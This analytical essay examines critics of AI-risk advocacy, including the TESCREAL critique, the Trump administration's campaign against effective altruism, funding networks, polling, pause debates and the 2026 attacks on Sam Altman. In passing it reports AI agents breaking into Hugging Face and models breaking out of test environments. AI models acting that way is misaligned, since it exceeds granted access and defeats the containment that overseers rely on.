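Timnit Gebru and Torres make a broader charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want people to use technology to live much longer and gain new abilities. Extropians and cosmists hope humanity will settle space and create many kinds of "posthuman" minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

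Gebru and Torres ask why companies are spending so much on AGI, a machine meant to do everything, when nobody has defined it well enough for engineers to test whether it is safe. They look for the answer in history. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of Britain's Eugenics Society, and they argue that later movements inherited the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence and their hope of breeding a better kind of human. The seven TESCREAL movements share members, donors and a vision of utopia. People from these movements went on to fund and staff the leading AI companies, some because they expected paradise and others because they feared extinction and wanted to build AGI safely.

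Gebru and Torres say the resulting race to build AGI has exploited workers, harmed marginalised groups and concentrated power, and that talk of saving humanity has helped those building it escape blame. They want companies to give up AGI and instead make tools that have a defined purpose and can be tested by engineers.

The recommendation that nobody should build a system too general to test does not depend on the history. An engineer who knows nothing about Huxley could agree with it, and Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to stop companies building superintelligence. The link with eugenics is a reason to look for prejudice in how these movements think about intelligence, but treating it as proof that AGI is harmless, or that people who fear AGI are wrong, would be the genetic fallacy.

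The argument is hard to test as an account of people's motives because the TESCREAL bundle is so broad. It includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Brennan accepts that the two share assumptions that outsiders might miss. Both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise have much in common that a medieval peasant would notice at once.

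Shared assumptions can explain why both men care so much about AI, but not why one wants to stop it and the other wants to speed it up. The seven beliefs also don't always come together. Brennan says effective altruists often worry about AI without being transhumanists, and that many people who work on AI have never heard of these movements. A survey could test the argument by asking AI researchers about all seven beliefs and about their hopes and fears for AI. If the beliefs lead people both to build AI and to fear it, researchers who reject them should be much less likely than the others to work on AGI or to expect catastrophe.

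Brennan also accuses Torres of objecting to ordinary moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for arguing that torturing one person would be better than an unimaginable number of people getting dust specks in their eyes, but nobody has the power to make that choice. Moral philosophers mostly ignore their own conclusions in daily life. Effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of theirs, "and there, of course, comes the danger", Brennan writes.

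Torres's best example of the danger is Bankman-Fried. Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud, and that every large movement contains some people who do evil. This is a fair defence of the members but a weaker one of the theory. People condemned the fraud after it had failed, which does not show whether a habit of maximising expected value made it easier for him to take other people's money, and one man's case is not enough to settle that.

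Brennan's last reply is to attack Torres's proposed alternative, which is to end economic growth and slow or completely halt technological innovation. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, and 96% do today. This shows that Torres's own utopia could harm people alive now, the same people Torres accuses longtermists of neglecting. But a bad alternative does not make longtermism right. Brennan's article is also mostly about Torres, so it leaves Gebru's complaint about untestable systems largely unanswered.

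The philosopher Alice Crary instead criticizes the point of view from which effective altruists judge the world. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), she argues that they try to be detached and impartial, and so see what they can count, such as lives saved per dollar, but overlook the institutions that made people poor. Wealthy donors find this comfortable because effective altruists ask for their money without questioning how they got it. *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023) extends the criticism to longtermists, who Crary thinks present humanity's dangers in a way that protects the economic system responsible for many of them.

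Side constraints and a portfolio of charities do not answer Crary's criticism, because she objects to how effective altruists see problems. Her criticism fits malaria nets better than AI policy, since advocates who ask for licensing laws, inspections and treaties are trying to change institutions, and nobody can count the lives a treaty saves per dollar. But much of this work goes on among experts, officials and donors, and the people the rules would affect have little part in it. Critics on the right have also attacked this arrangement.

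### Lenin's vanguard and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to armies, governments and companies. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, published by The Free Press on 14 September 2026, Sankar (2026) calls effective altruism (EA) the unseen force behind the debate about AI safety and objects to its principle of impartiality. He argues that if everyone's welfare counts equally, an effective altruist has no reason to put the United States ahead of other countries, humans ahead of shrimp, or living children ahead of countless later generations. He also describes EA as a movement of overlapping institutions and fortunes that wants to control AI and restrict the public's access to it. He compares its members to Lenin's "vanguard", a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into the future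 and the right to make others obey. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*, reports that Sankar also uses Bankman-Fried as a warning that EA rhetoric can hide self-interest.

The charge of impartiality does little to discredit warnings of extinction. If AI killed everyone, it would kill every American family, so a nationalist who believed the warnings would have as much reason as an effective altruist to act on them.

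The comparison with Lenin is partly apt. Advocates think they have seen something important that most people have missed, and some want governments to enforce rules on people who disagree. But Lenin's party took power by force, and in January 1918 it shut down an elected assembly in which it held a minority of the seats. Most AI risk advocates publish their proposals and ask elected legislators to vote for them. The people who run the AI companies are a small group with unusual beliefs who are already deciding the future of AI without a vote, and they would have more freedom to do so if the advocates lost.

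Sankar went further on CBS on 11 October, saying that many people building AI had filled a "god-shaped hole" in their hearts with "the machine God of AGI", which he called a "mass psychosis". As evidence, he said that many AI researchers had taken up smoking to show how sure they were that AI would cure cancer. Gruber (2026), in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*, enjoyed the story but noted that Sankar had named nobody. Even if it is true, the story is about people with too much faith in AI's benefits. People who expect AI to kill them within ten years are unlikely to smoke because they trust it to cure cancer.

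Palantir sells AI software, so it gains if governments regulate AI lightly. But it still works with Anthropic, and Sankar has said he does not regret it (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). It is therefore unlikely that he simply wants to hurt Anthropic.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, focuses on the organisation and funding of the groups that warn of catastrophe. He calls them a "Doomer Industrial Complex", well funded and staffed in part by former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with competition from open-source AI. Some of the alarm was certainly coordinated, since 1,224 employees signed the same letter.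 But Amodei was discussing these fears in 2013, 13 years before the elections, so they were not invented to influence them.

### Where the left and the right part company

The two attacks sound alike. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), which appeared four days after Sankar's essay, Torres describes the TESCREAL movements as "a new, secular religion" and calls EA a "dangerous cult". Later that month, a memo that tried to portray EA as a cultish fringe circulated in the White House. Its author, a political adviser to Trump outside the White House staff, accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families" and "future hypothetical people over the living", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Torres, who has no sympathy for Trump, has been making the complaint about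 hypothetical people for years.

Torres calls Dario Amodei one of the first effective altruists, and the memo lists him among the people who built the movement's network. But Anthropic's Daniela Amodei has said she does not identify with effective altruism, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape Claude's character, says it is "not a theme of the organization".

The agreement ends when either side says what the ideology does to AI.

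| | Gebru and Torres | Sankar, Sacks and the White House memo |
|---|---|---|
| Whom effective altruists neglect | Living people, especially the poor and marginalised | American citizens and their families |
| What their ideas do to AI | Drive companies to build AGI | Slow AI down and keep it from the public |
| What should happen instead | Companies should stop trying to build AGI | Companies should build it faster, with few new rules |

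Effective altruism is a large movement. Some of its members helped to found AI companies, and others campaign to regulate them. A critic who blames the ideology for one of these effects has to explain the other. If the same beliefs lead one person to build AGI and another to try to ban it, their choices must also depend on something else, such as how dangerous they think AGI is, whether they were offered a job or how much they trust their own judgement.

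Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, blames Republicans and their Silicon Valley allies for an "out-of-control AI race" and describes plans for an institute to oppose the TESCREAL ideologies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants AI stopped but thinks effective altruism is the wrong movement to do it, because effective altruists have grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to machines. Trump's allies, by contrast, think effective altruists are strangling the industry.

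### What the money shows

Much of the evidence for an organised network concerns one funder, Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By November 2025, when it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it had directed more than $4 billion in grants, mostly to causes other than AI, such as global health. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) mentions a reported $30 million gift to OpenAI in 2017.

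In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in Washington. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that placed the fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

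Citizens have good reason to want to know who funds policy advice. A legislator who gets similar advice from a fellow in her office, a RAND report and a nonprofit's witness may think three independent sources agree, when one donor has supported all of them. A private donor who pays the people writing the rules also has influence that voters did not grant. This would be true even if every fellow were honest and every rule sensible, and equally true if a chip maker paid for the fellows.

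A funder can create the appearance of agreement by choosing whom to support, so the grants do not show that anyone changed their opinions for money. Suppose that 20 of 100 AI researchers expect catastrophe, and a worried donor gives grants to ten of them. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, but a legislator who meets only those ten will find that all of them expect catastrophe, compared with 20% of the field. The remedy is to ask researchers whom the donor did not fund. Surveys of AI researchers have included such people, and they show that the worry is common well beyond the advocates.

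Comparing what people wrote before and after receiving grants would be one way to test whether the money changed their opinions. Amodei and Yudkowsky held their views long before most of this money arrived, and Hinton and Bengio were famous scientists who did not need it. The money probably mattered more for younger people, who could make a career of AI safety only because somebody was paying for it. Someone whose salary, colleagues and reputation all depend on the danger would find it hard to conclude that the danger was small.

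Brennan replies to Torres that every social movement raises funds, takes part in government and cultivates journalists. This answers the suggestion of a dark conspiracy, but ordinary lobbying also deserves scrutiny, especially when the lobbyists have a great deal of money. Torres predicts that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring billions of dollars into EA. If so, the movement's finances will depend more on the share price of an AI company. This should worry Williams more than Sacks, because donors who owned those shares would have a financial reason not to support anyone trying to shut the company down.

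### The administration's campaign

The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it began its campaign against effective altruism in September. Earlier in 2026 the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled in Anthropic's favour in late August, according to PBS News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Hegseth has accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the US military into submission. He seems to have been referring to the dispute, and probably said it months before the campaign.

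By 10 September, two days after Coxon's warning, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had dismissed it. He also confirmed that 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

On 14 September Trump responded to the warnings, and to Amodei's call two days earlier for a slowdown, with a series of posts on Truth Social. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and put them on his list of hoaxes, alongside climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang during Huang's on-stage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".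 Basu describes this as Trump adding his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies were already telling.

By the next day the Pentagon had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Michael had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 16 September an account linked to the department published a picture of Trump with a raised fist above the Pentagon, with a caption saying the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), a student newspaper article about TESCREAL, opens with this picture. On 17 September Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The White House memo against EA and Amodei began to circulate the following week.

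EA was a convenient opponent. Forlini cites a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum in which 70% of members leaned left, 75% were white and about 69% were men, with an average age of 32. Some members support open borders. By attacking EA, officials can avoid discussing whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous. The merits of the administration's policy argument, that a slowdown would let China catch up, do not depend on EA.

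The attack also leaves out many of the people who gave the warnings. Altman and Musk had joined Amodei in calling for a slowdown, but Trump's allies focused their criticism on Amodei. Sources told Curi and Caputo that his politics made him an easy target, and a senior official said that White House staff had earlier advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Some Democrats dislike EA too. One donor, who had invested in an AI company, called EA's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

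### What Americans told pollsters

Many Americans already shared the fear that the administration was calling a fringe belief. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted online. In the poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. The total was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. Overall, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause.

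These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the fear depends on longtermism or transhumanism, since few of Trump's voters can follow either. Effective altruists may still have helped spread the fear, because people can pick up a warning without the philosophy behind it. The hoax theory also had limited support in the poll. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

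Forlini cites the 63% and suggests that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, but the poll cannot show this. Public First questioned people from 13 to 15 September, so some of them answered before Trump's posts and almost none had seen much of the campaign. Coxon's resignation, the Hugging Face break-in and the calls for a slowdown were also in the news. To detect the campaign's effect, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after it, then separate that effect from those of everything else that happened that month.

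Later polls asked different questions, so they cannot supply the missing comparison, but they also found widespread concern.

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted development slowed but not stopped.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others.
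- Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by AP-NORC in which eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control.

Concern about AI is becoming more partisan. In a survey from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

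The gap therefore opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives did not become less worried. The two measurements were three years apart, so most of the change may have come before the campaign. Liberals may have come to distrust AI because they distrust Trump and the executives who support him, or conservatives may have heard bad news about AI and discounted it because they trust those same people. In either case, people would be judging the danger partly by their opinion of the messengers, which is a poor way to estimate the chance of extinction.

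## How the warnings may have hastened the danger

Some critics accept that AI risk advocates are sincere, and even that the danger may be real, but say the advocates have made it worse. In their view, the advocates told clever and ambitious people that a machine could become more powerful than all of humanity, and this gave some of those people the idea of building one.

Landau-Taylor makes this argument in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), published in the political magazine Palladium. He has spent years on the edges of the rationalist community and sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. Torres, who wants companies to stop trying to build AGI, had made much the same argument in *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, published in Salon in June 2024.

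According to Landau-Taylor, the advocates first convinced technology entrepreneurs that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful, and the entrepreneurs responded by founding DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic. The advocates are now telling governments the same thing. He expects the US government to develop the technology for military purposes, as it has done with every powerful new technology for a century, and probably with the same researchers. He compares the advocates to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and got coal-burning plants instead.

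Landau-Taylor wants people worried about AI to repair universities, companies and the civil service, so that society can cope with AGI whenever it arrives. Torres wants governments to stop listening to the advocates, whom Torres likens to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain.

Landau-Taylor also thinks the advocates should have foreseen this. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of whom then headed MIRI, whether publicity about the danger might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both thought this entirely plausible, and that neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. If his memory is right, the leaders were careless about a risk they understood. But we can't infer from this how much they actually sped AI up, because that depends on what would have happened without them.

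### DeepMind's first investors

In 2001 Yudkowsky set up a mailing list, SL4, partly to discuss how to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, contributed to it. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and dangers of superhuman AI. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010. According to Torres in Salon, Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion afterwards and asked him to finance DeepMind, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced of the danger, invested in the company the next year.

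Legg and Hassabis had chosen their goal before they met Thiel, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008. But they lacked money, and in 2010 very few investors would have funded an attempt at AGI. They might have found someone else in a year or two, or they might have given up and taken university jobs. Torres says only that DeepMind might not have got off the ground without the conference, "or at least not when it did".

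The rest of the field depended much less on Yudkowsky's circle. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, including Hinton, won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two video-game graphics cards. Large technology companies then began competing to hire people who could do the same. In 2017 Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models. Both events would probably have happened without a conference in San Francisco. The advocates probably made DeepMind happen sooner, but they sped up AI as a whole by less.

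### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

The advocates' part in founding OpenAI is easier to show, because the founders wrote about their reasons. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety, and Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter that came out of it. That May, Sam Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". By the end of the year all three were co-founders of OpenAI. Altman's email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

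Altman has also credited Yudkowsky directly. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many of OpenAI's people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Torres thinks Altman was partly teasing a man who had spent months complaining about the race. Altman also had something to gain by sharing the responsibility with a critic. But his account is good evidence about OpenAI, because he knows why he started it, and weaker evidence about DeepMind, where he was repeating what others had told him.

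Altman meant it at least partly as praise. He said Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it, because he thought the world would be safest if AGI came soon and improved gradually. Someone who agrees with Altman about that can accept the whole history without concluding that the warnings backfired.

Without the fear of a Google monopoly, Musk would have had less reason to fund a rival laboratory, and some of its researchers would have had less reason to turn down better salaries. That fear probably sped up the race, and this link looks like the strongest in the critics' history. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but was reluctant to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months every large technology company was hurrying to catch up. Somebody else would have released a popular chatbot eventually, perhaps a year or two later.

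Critics mention Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI more than any other link, but it probably did less to speed AI up than the others. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years from 2017, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. OpenAI later disclosed that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was roughly a fifth of the total. That is a lot for a charity, but Microsoft has since put in $13 billion, more than 400 times the grant, and OpenAI would very likely have survived without Open Philanthropy.

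The grant should therefore be judged mainly by what the board seat achieved. Karnofsky gave it up in 2021 because of his ties to Anthropic, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, took his place. In November 2023 she and three other directors removed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. An effective altruist did have a vote on who ran the company, as Open Philanthropy had hoped, but the vote had little effect when she used it.

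### "If it's going to happen anyway"

The reasoning in Altman's email turns a warning into a reason to race. If someone is certain to build AGI, people who fear it and stay out only let a less careful person get there first. Torres gives this as one reason people who feared AGI founded companies to build it, and adds that many of them also thought themselves cleverer and more rational than other people.

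The reasoning is tempting because it can be correct for one person considered alone. Suppose a founder thinks a careless company will build AGI whatever she does, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. She thinks her own company would run only a 10% risk and has a 50% chance of building it first. She then seems to lower the overall risk to 15% by entering the race.

But a second competitor leaves both companies less time for testing. If the hurry adds eight percentage points to the risk whichever company wins, the overall risk becomes 23%, and she has made things worse. On these numbers, entering helps only if the hurry adds less than five points. She also has to be right that she is the careful one, which she is badly placed to judge.

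Several founders have reasoned this way. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they doubted that it took safety seriously enough. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced xAI four months later. Each new company gave the existing ones a new rival and more reason to hurry.

OpenAI foresaw the problem, and its 2018 charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival comes close to building AGI first. The promise applies only if OpenAI agrees that the rival is both close and careful, and companies whose founders split from each other are unlikely to agree about that.

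It is harder to say whether AGI was going to happen anyway. In a book excerpt published by the online magazine AI Frontiers, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that stopping the race is entirely possible and that business interests are the obstacle. In 2015 perhaps a few hundred people could have done the work, and if those who feared AGI had all refused, the rest would have gone more slowly. The claim that AGI is inevitable is closer to the truth in 2026, when several rich companies know how to train these models, but that is partly because people acted on the claim.

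Yudkowsky never drew Altman's conclusion, and he wants governments to shut the work down. Landau-Taylor reports that leading advocates regret their role in launching the companies. The warning alone did not start the race, because the founders also had to believe that nobody could stop AGI and that they would handle it better than others. Yudkowsky spent years arguing against the second belief.

### Effective altruists and Anthropic

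Effective altruists have closer ties to Anthropic than to any other AI company. Tallinn invested $25 million and led the company's first large funding round, worth $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz also invested early, and Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, later added $500 million. Dario Amodei had shared a house with Karnofsky. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and a long-standing effective altruist, was briefly a trustee of the trust that helps govern Anthropic. He resigned to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work.

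Amodei and his colleagues had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, so they could probably have raised money from ordinary investors. Those investors might have been less patient with a company that said it cared more about safety than sales. If the team had stayed, OpenAI would have kept some of its best researchers and had one fewer competitor. Anthropic may therefore have either sped up or slowed down AI development in its first year or two, but once it was selling models as good as OpenAI's, the competition almost certainly made both companies move faster.

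Anthropic's early history shows how strong the pressure was. The company had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude the following March. But Anthropic also published a policy in September 2023 that tied its precautions to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. This partly supports Amodei's claim that a careful company can make its rivals compete on safety, although all three companies wrote their own rules and can change them.

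Effective altruists may have helped AI companies more with recruits than with money. According to Landau-Taylor, the movement's leaders invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at its conferences from 2015, and fully supported this until 2022, when some began to criticise the companies in public. Many of the recruits would have worked in technology anyway, but some joined an AI company only because they thought it was the best place to prevent a catastrophe. Some of their work there improved the models. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it safer and also much easier to sell.

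Williams concluded in November 2026 that "humanists" should take the lead in stopping AI, both because of these ties and because he thinks effective altruists are too willing to hand the future to machines. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, similarly says in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Hendrycks organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so the people in this dispute all fear extinction.

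Effective altruists had been arguing about this among themselves. One campaigner told them that trying to influence the companies from within did not work, and that she was finished with anyone on the industry's "money and glory payroll". A reader who had given $30,000 to PauseAI objected to being dismissed along with the rest. Another cited a survey in which only 5% of users of the movement's online forum wanted AI to speed up.

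The 5% figure is a fair answer to anyone who thinks effective altruists want a race, but not to Williams's point that people can oppose the race and still be unable to fight it. Someone whose friends, spouse or former housemates work at Anthropic will find it hard to campaign for closing it. The same ties have also been useful. Jacob Coxon and the employees who signed the July 2026 letter could describe what people inside the companies fear because they worked there. A movement of complete outsiders would be freer to demand a ban but would know much less about the work it wanted to ban.

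### Whether slowing down would help

Most advocates now want to slow AI down, and Landau-Taylor thinks this would fail too. In his view, American institutions have been getting worse for decades, so the government would be less competent if AGI arrived in 2032 than if it arrived in 2027. Nobody knows when AGI is coming or when institutions will recover, so an arbitrary delay is as likely to hurt as to help.

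Several readers who share the advocates' fears replied that he had misunderstood why the advocates want more time. They want it for technical research on controlling AI, which accumulates even while governments decay. A theorem or testing method from 2026 will still be available in 2032. This seems right, but it is a good reason for delay only if the research is making progress, and one of those who replied had come to doubt that even a century of work would be enough.

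Others said that most policy groups are not trying to delay anything, but are asking for openness from the companies, money for safety research and the groundwork for international agreements, all of which would be useful whenever AGI arrived. One reader estimated that about $100 million a year is spent on safety and about $200 billion on making AI more capable. A frightened government could multiply the smaller sum a thousandfold but could hardly do the same with the larger one, so even if it responded by spending money, it might do more for safety than for speed. That would happen only if frightened governments chose to spend on safety, and Landau-Taylor's history of military research suggests that they would not.

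The replies expose a weakness in the acceleration argument, which considers how soon AGI arrives but not how well prepared the world is when it does. Suppose that without the advocates AGI would have arrived in 2045, after 100 safety researchers had worked for ten years, a total of 1,000 researcher-years. Suppose that with them it arrives in 2030, after an average of 200 researchers have worked for 15 years, a total of 3,000. The advocates would then have brought the danger 15 years closer but left the world better prepared for it. If the average were only 50 researchers, the total would be 750, and they would have brought the danger closer and left the world less prepared. These numbers are invented, and no critic or advocate has produced real ones that would settle the matter.

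Nora Belrose made a more technical case against delay in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), a reply to calls for a moratorium like that year's pause letter. Belrose, who then led research on the inner workings of models at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, predicted that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe in several ways.

Belrose expected a pause to harm safety research first. Researchers learn to control AI by trying methods on real models and seeing what fails, and a pause would have confined them to models no better than GPT-4. She thought something similar had already happened in the years before large language models, when researchers had little but theory to work on and made poor progress. Supporters of a pause replied that nobody understood even GPT-4, so there was plenty left to study.

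Belrose's objection to a pause is much weaker in 2026. Researchers now have models that can prove famous conjectures and break out of a test environment, and they could study these models during a pause. Amodei, who opposed a pause in 2023 on grounds close to Belrose's, changed his mind for this reason. Belrose could still reply that the models most in need of study are always those not yet built.

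She also feared a sudden jump when the pause ended. A ban on training large models would not stop chips from getting cheaper or programmers from finding better methods. If chips halve in price every two years and methods become twice as efficient every year, then after a four-year pause the same money buys 4 × 16 = 64 times as much effective computing power. A company could use all of it at once, before anyone had studied the intermediate models.

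After the jump, AI would be no more advanced than if nobody had paused, so the world would miss the gradual steps but have no less time. A government could also lift the ban in stages, or limit chip production as well as chip use. But the objection to a pause has grown stronger since 2023, because companies are building data centres on a far larger scale. If a pause stopped training but let construction continue, the stock of unused chips would be enormous.

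Belrose also worried that a pause would push the work underground or into countries with looser rules. The Trump administration makes a version of this argument about China. The argument applies more to a pause by one country than to an international one, and supporters of a pause reply that data centres large enough to train the best models are hard to hide. It also assumes that the companies now in front are more careful than whoever would replace them. That was easier to believe before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet. It may still be true, because the replacements could be even less careful.

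Nobody has tested these predictions. In April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the six-month pause the letter asked for might have changed little. Anthropic's six-week training delay in the winter of 2026 is much too short to show whether a long halt would produce a jump.

### The attacks of April 2026

Critics have also blamed the warnings for violence. According to prosecutors, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 and set fire to an outer gate. Newsday (2026) reports that less than an hour later he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Surveillance images allegedly show him striking the glass doors with a chair. Nobody was hurt.

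The evidence of his motive comes mostly from a document that police say he was carrying. It discussed the danger of AI and "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint quoted in Fortune (2026). It also called for killing AI chief executives and investors, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Prosecutors say he also had a list of executives' names and addresses. He faces federal charges over the firebomb and state charges that include attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty.

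His lawyer told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were meanwhile looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him.

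If the document is his, fear of extinction was part of the motive. Psychosis would not rule that out, since people who are losing touch with reality often base their fears on what they have been reading. But psychosis would make it harder to know whether he would have attacked someone else for another reason if he had never heard of AI risk.

The second incident that weekend is much weaker evidence. Early on 12 April someone fired a gun from a passing car near Altman's home, and police arrested two people. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* treats this as another attempt on Altman by followers of the same movement. But Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, reports that it was unclear whether the pair had meant to hit his house. The initial charge was negligent discharge of a firearm, and OpenAI said it had no indication that the home was a target,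 according to Gizchina. Nothing on record connects the two suspects with fears about AI.

Other threats that spring had varied motives. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that an executive was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as punishment for what he said was a theft. That grievance has no obvious link to fears of extinction.

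Dossier also argues that if AI really threatens everyone's life, and petitions and laws fail to stop it, nothing would forbid a consistent utilitarian from using violence. The article presents this as a trap the movement cannot escape. Most advocates would answer that some acts are wrong whatever the stakes. Even a strict utilitarian has a practical reason to reject violence, because killing an executive would not stop a company with thousands of employees and would discredit everyone asking for a law. Yudkowsky has made this answer harder to get across by arguing that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that break an international treaty. He was writing about states enforcing an agreement, as they do with weapons, but a frightened reader may miss the distinction.

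Advocacy groups condemned the firebombing at once. PauseAI confirmed that Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said that violence "is antithetical to everything we stand for". Stop AI denied any involvement. Even Dossier accepts that these statements were sincere.

By September, pollsters had found that 63% of American adults, well over 150 million people, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Almost none of them have attacked anyone, so the belief alone very rarely leads to violence. But a warning that reaches so many people will also reach a few who are unstable or desperate, and a single attacker can kill someone. Advocates can foresee this as well as their critics can, so they have reason to describe the danger carefully, just as newspapers take care when they report suicides.

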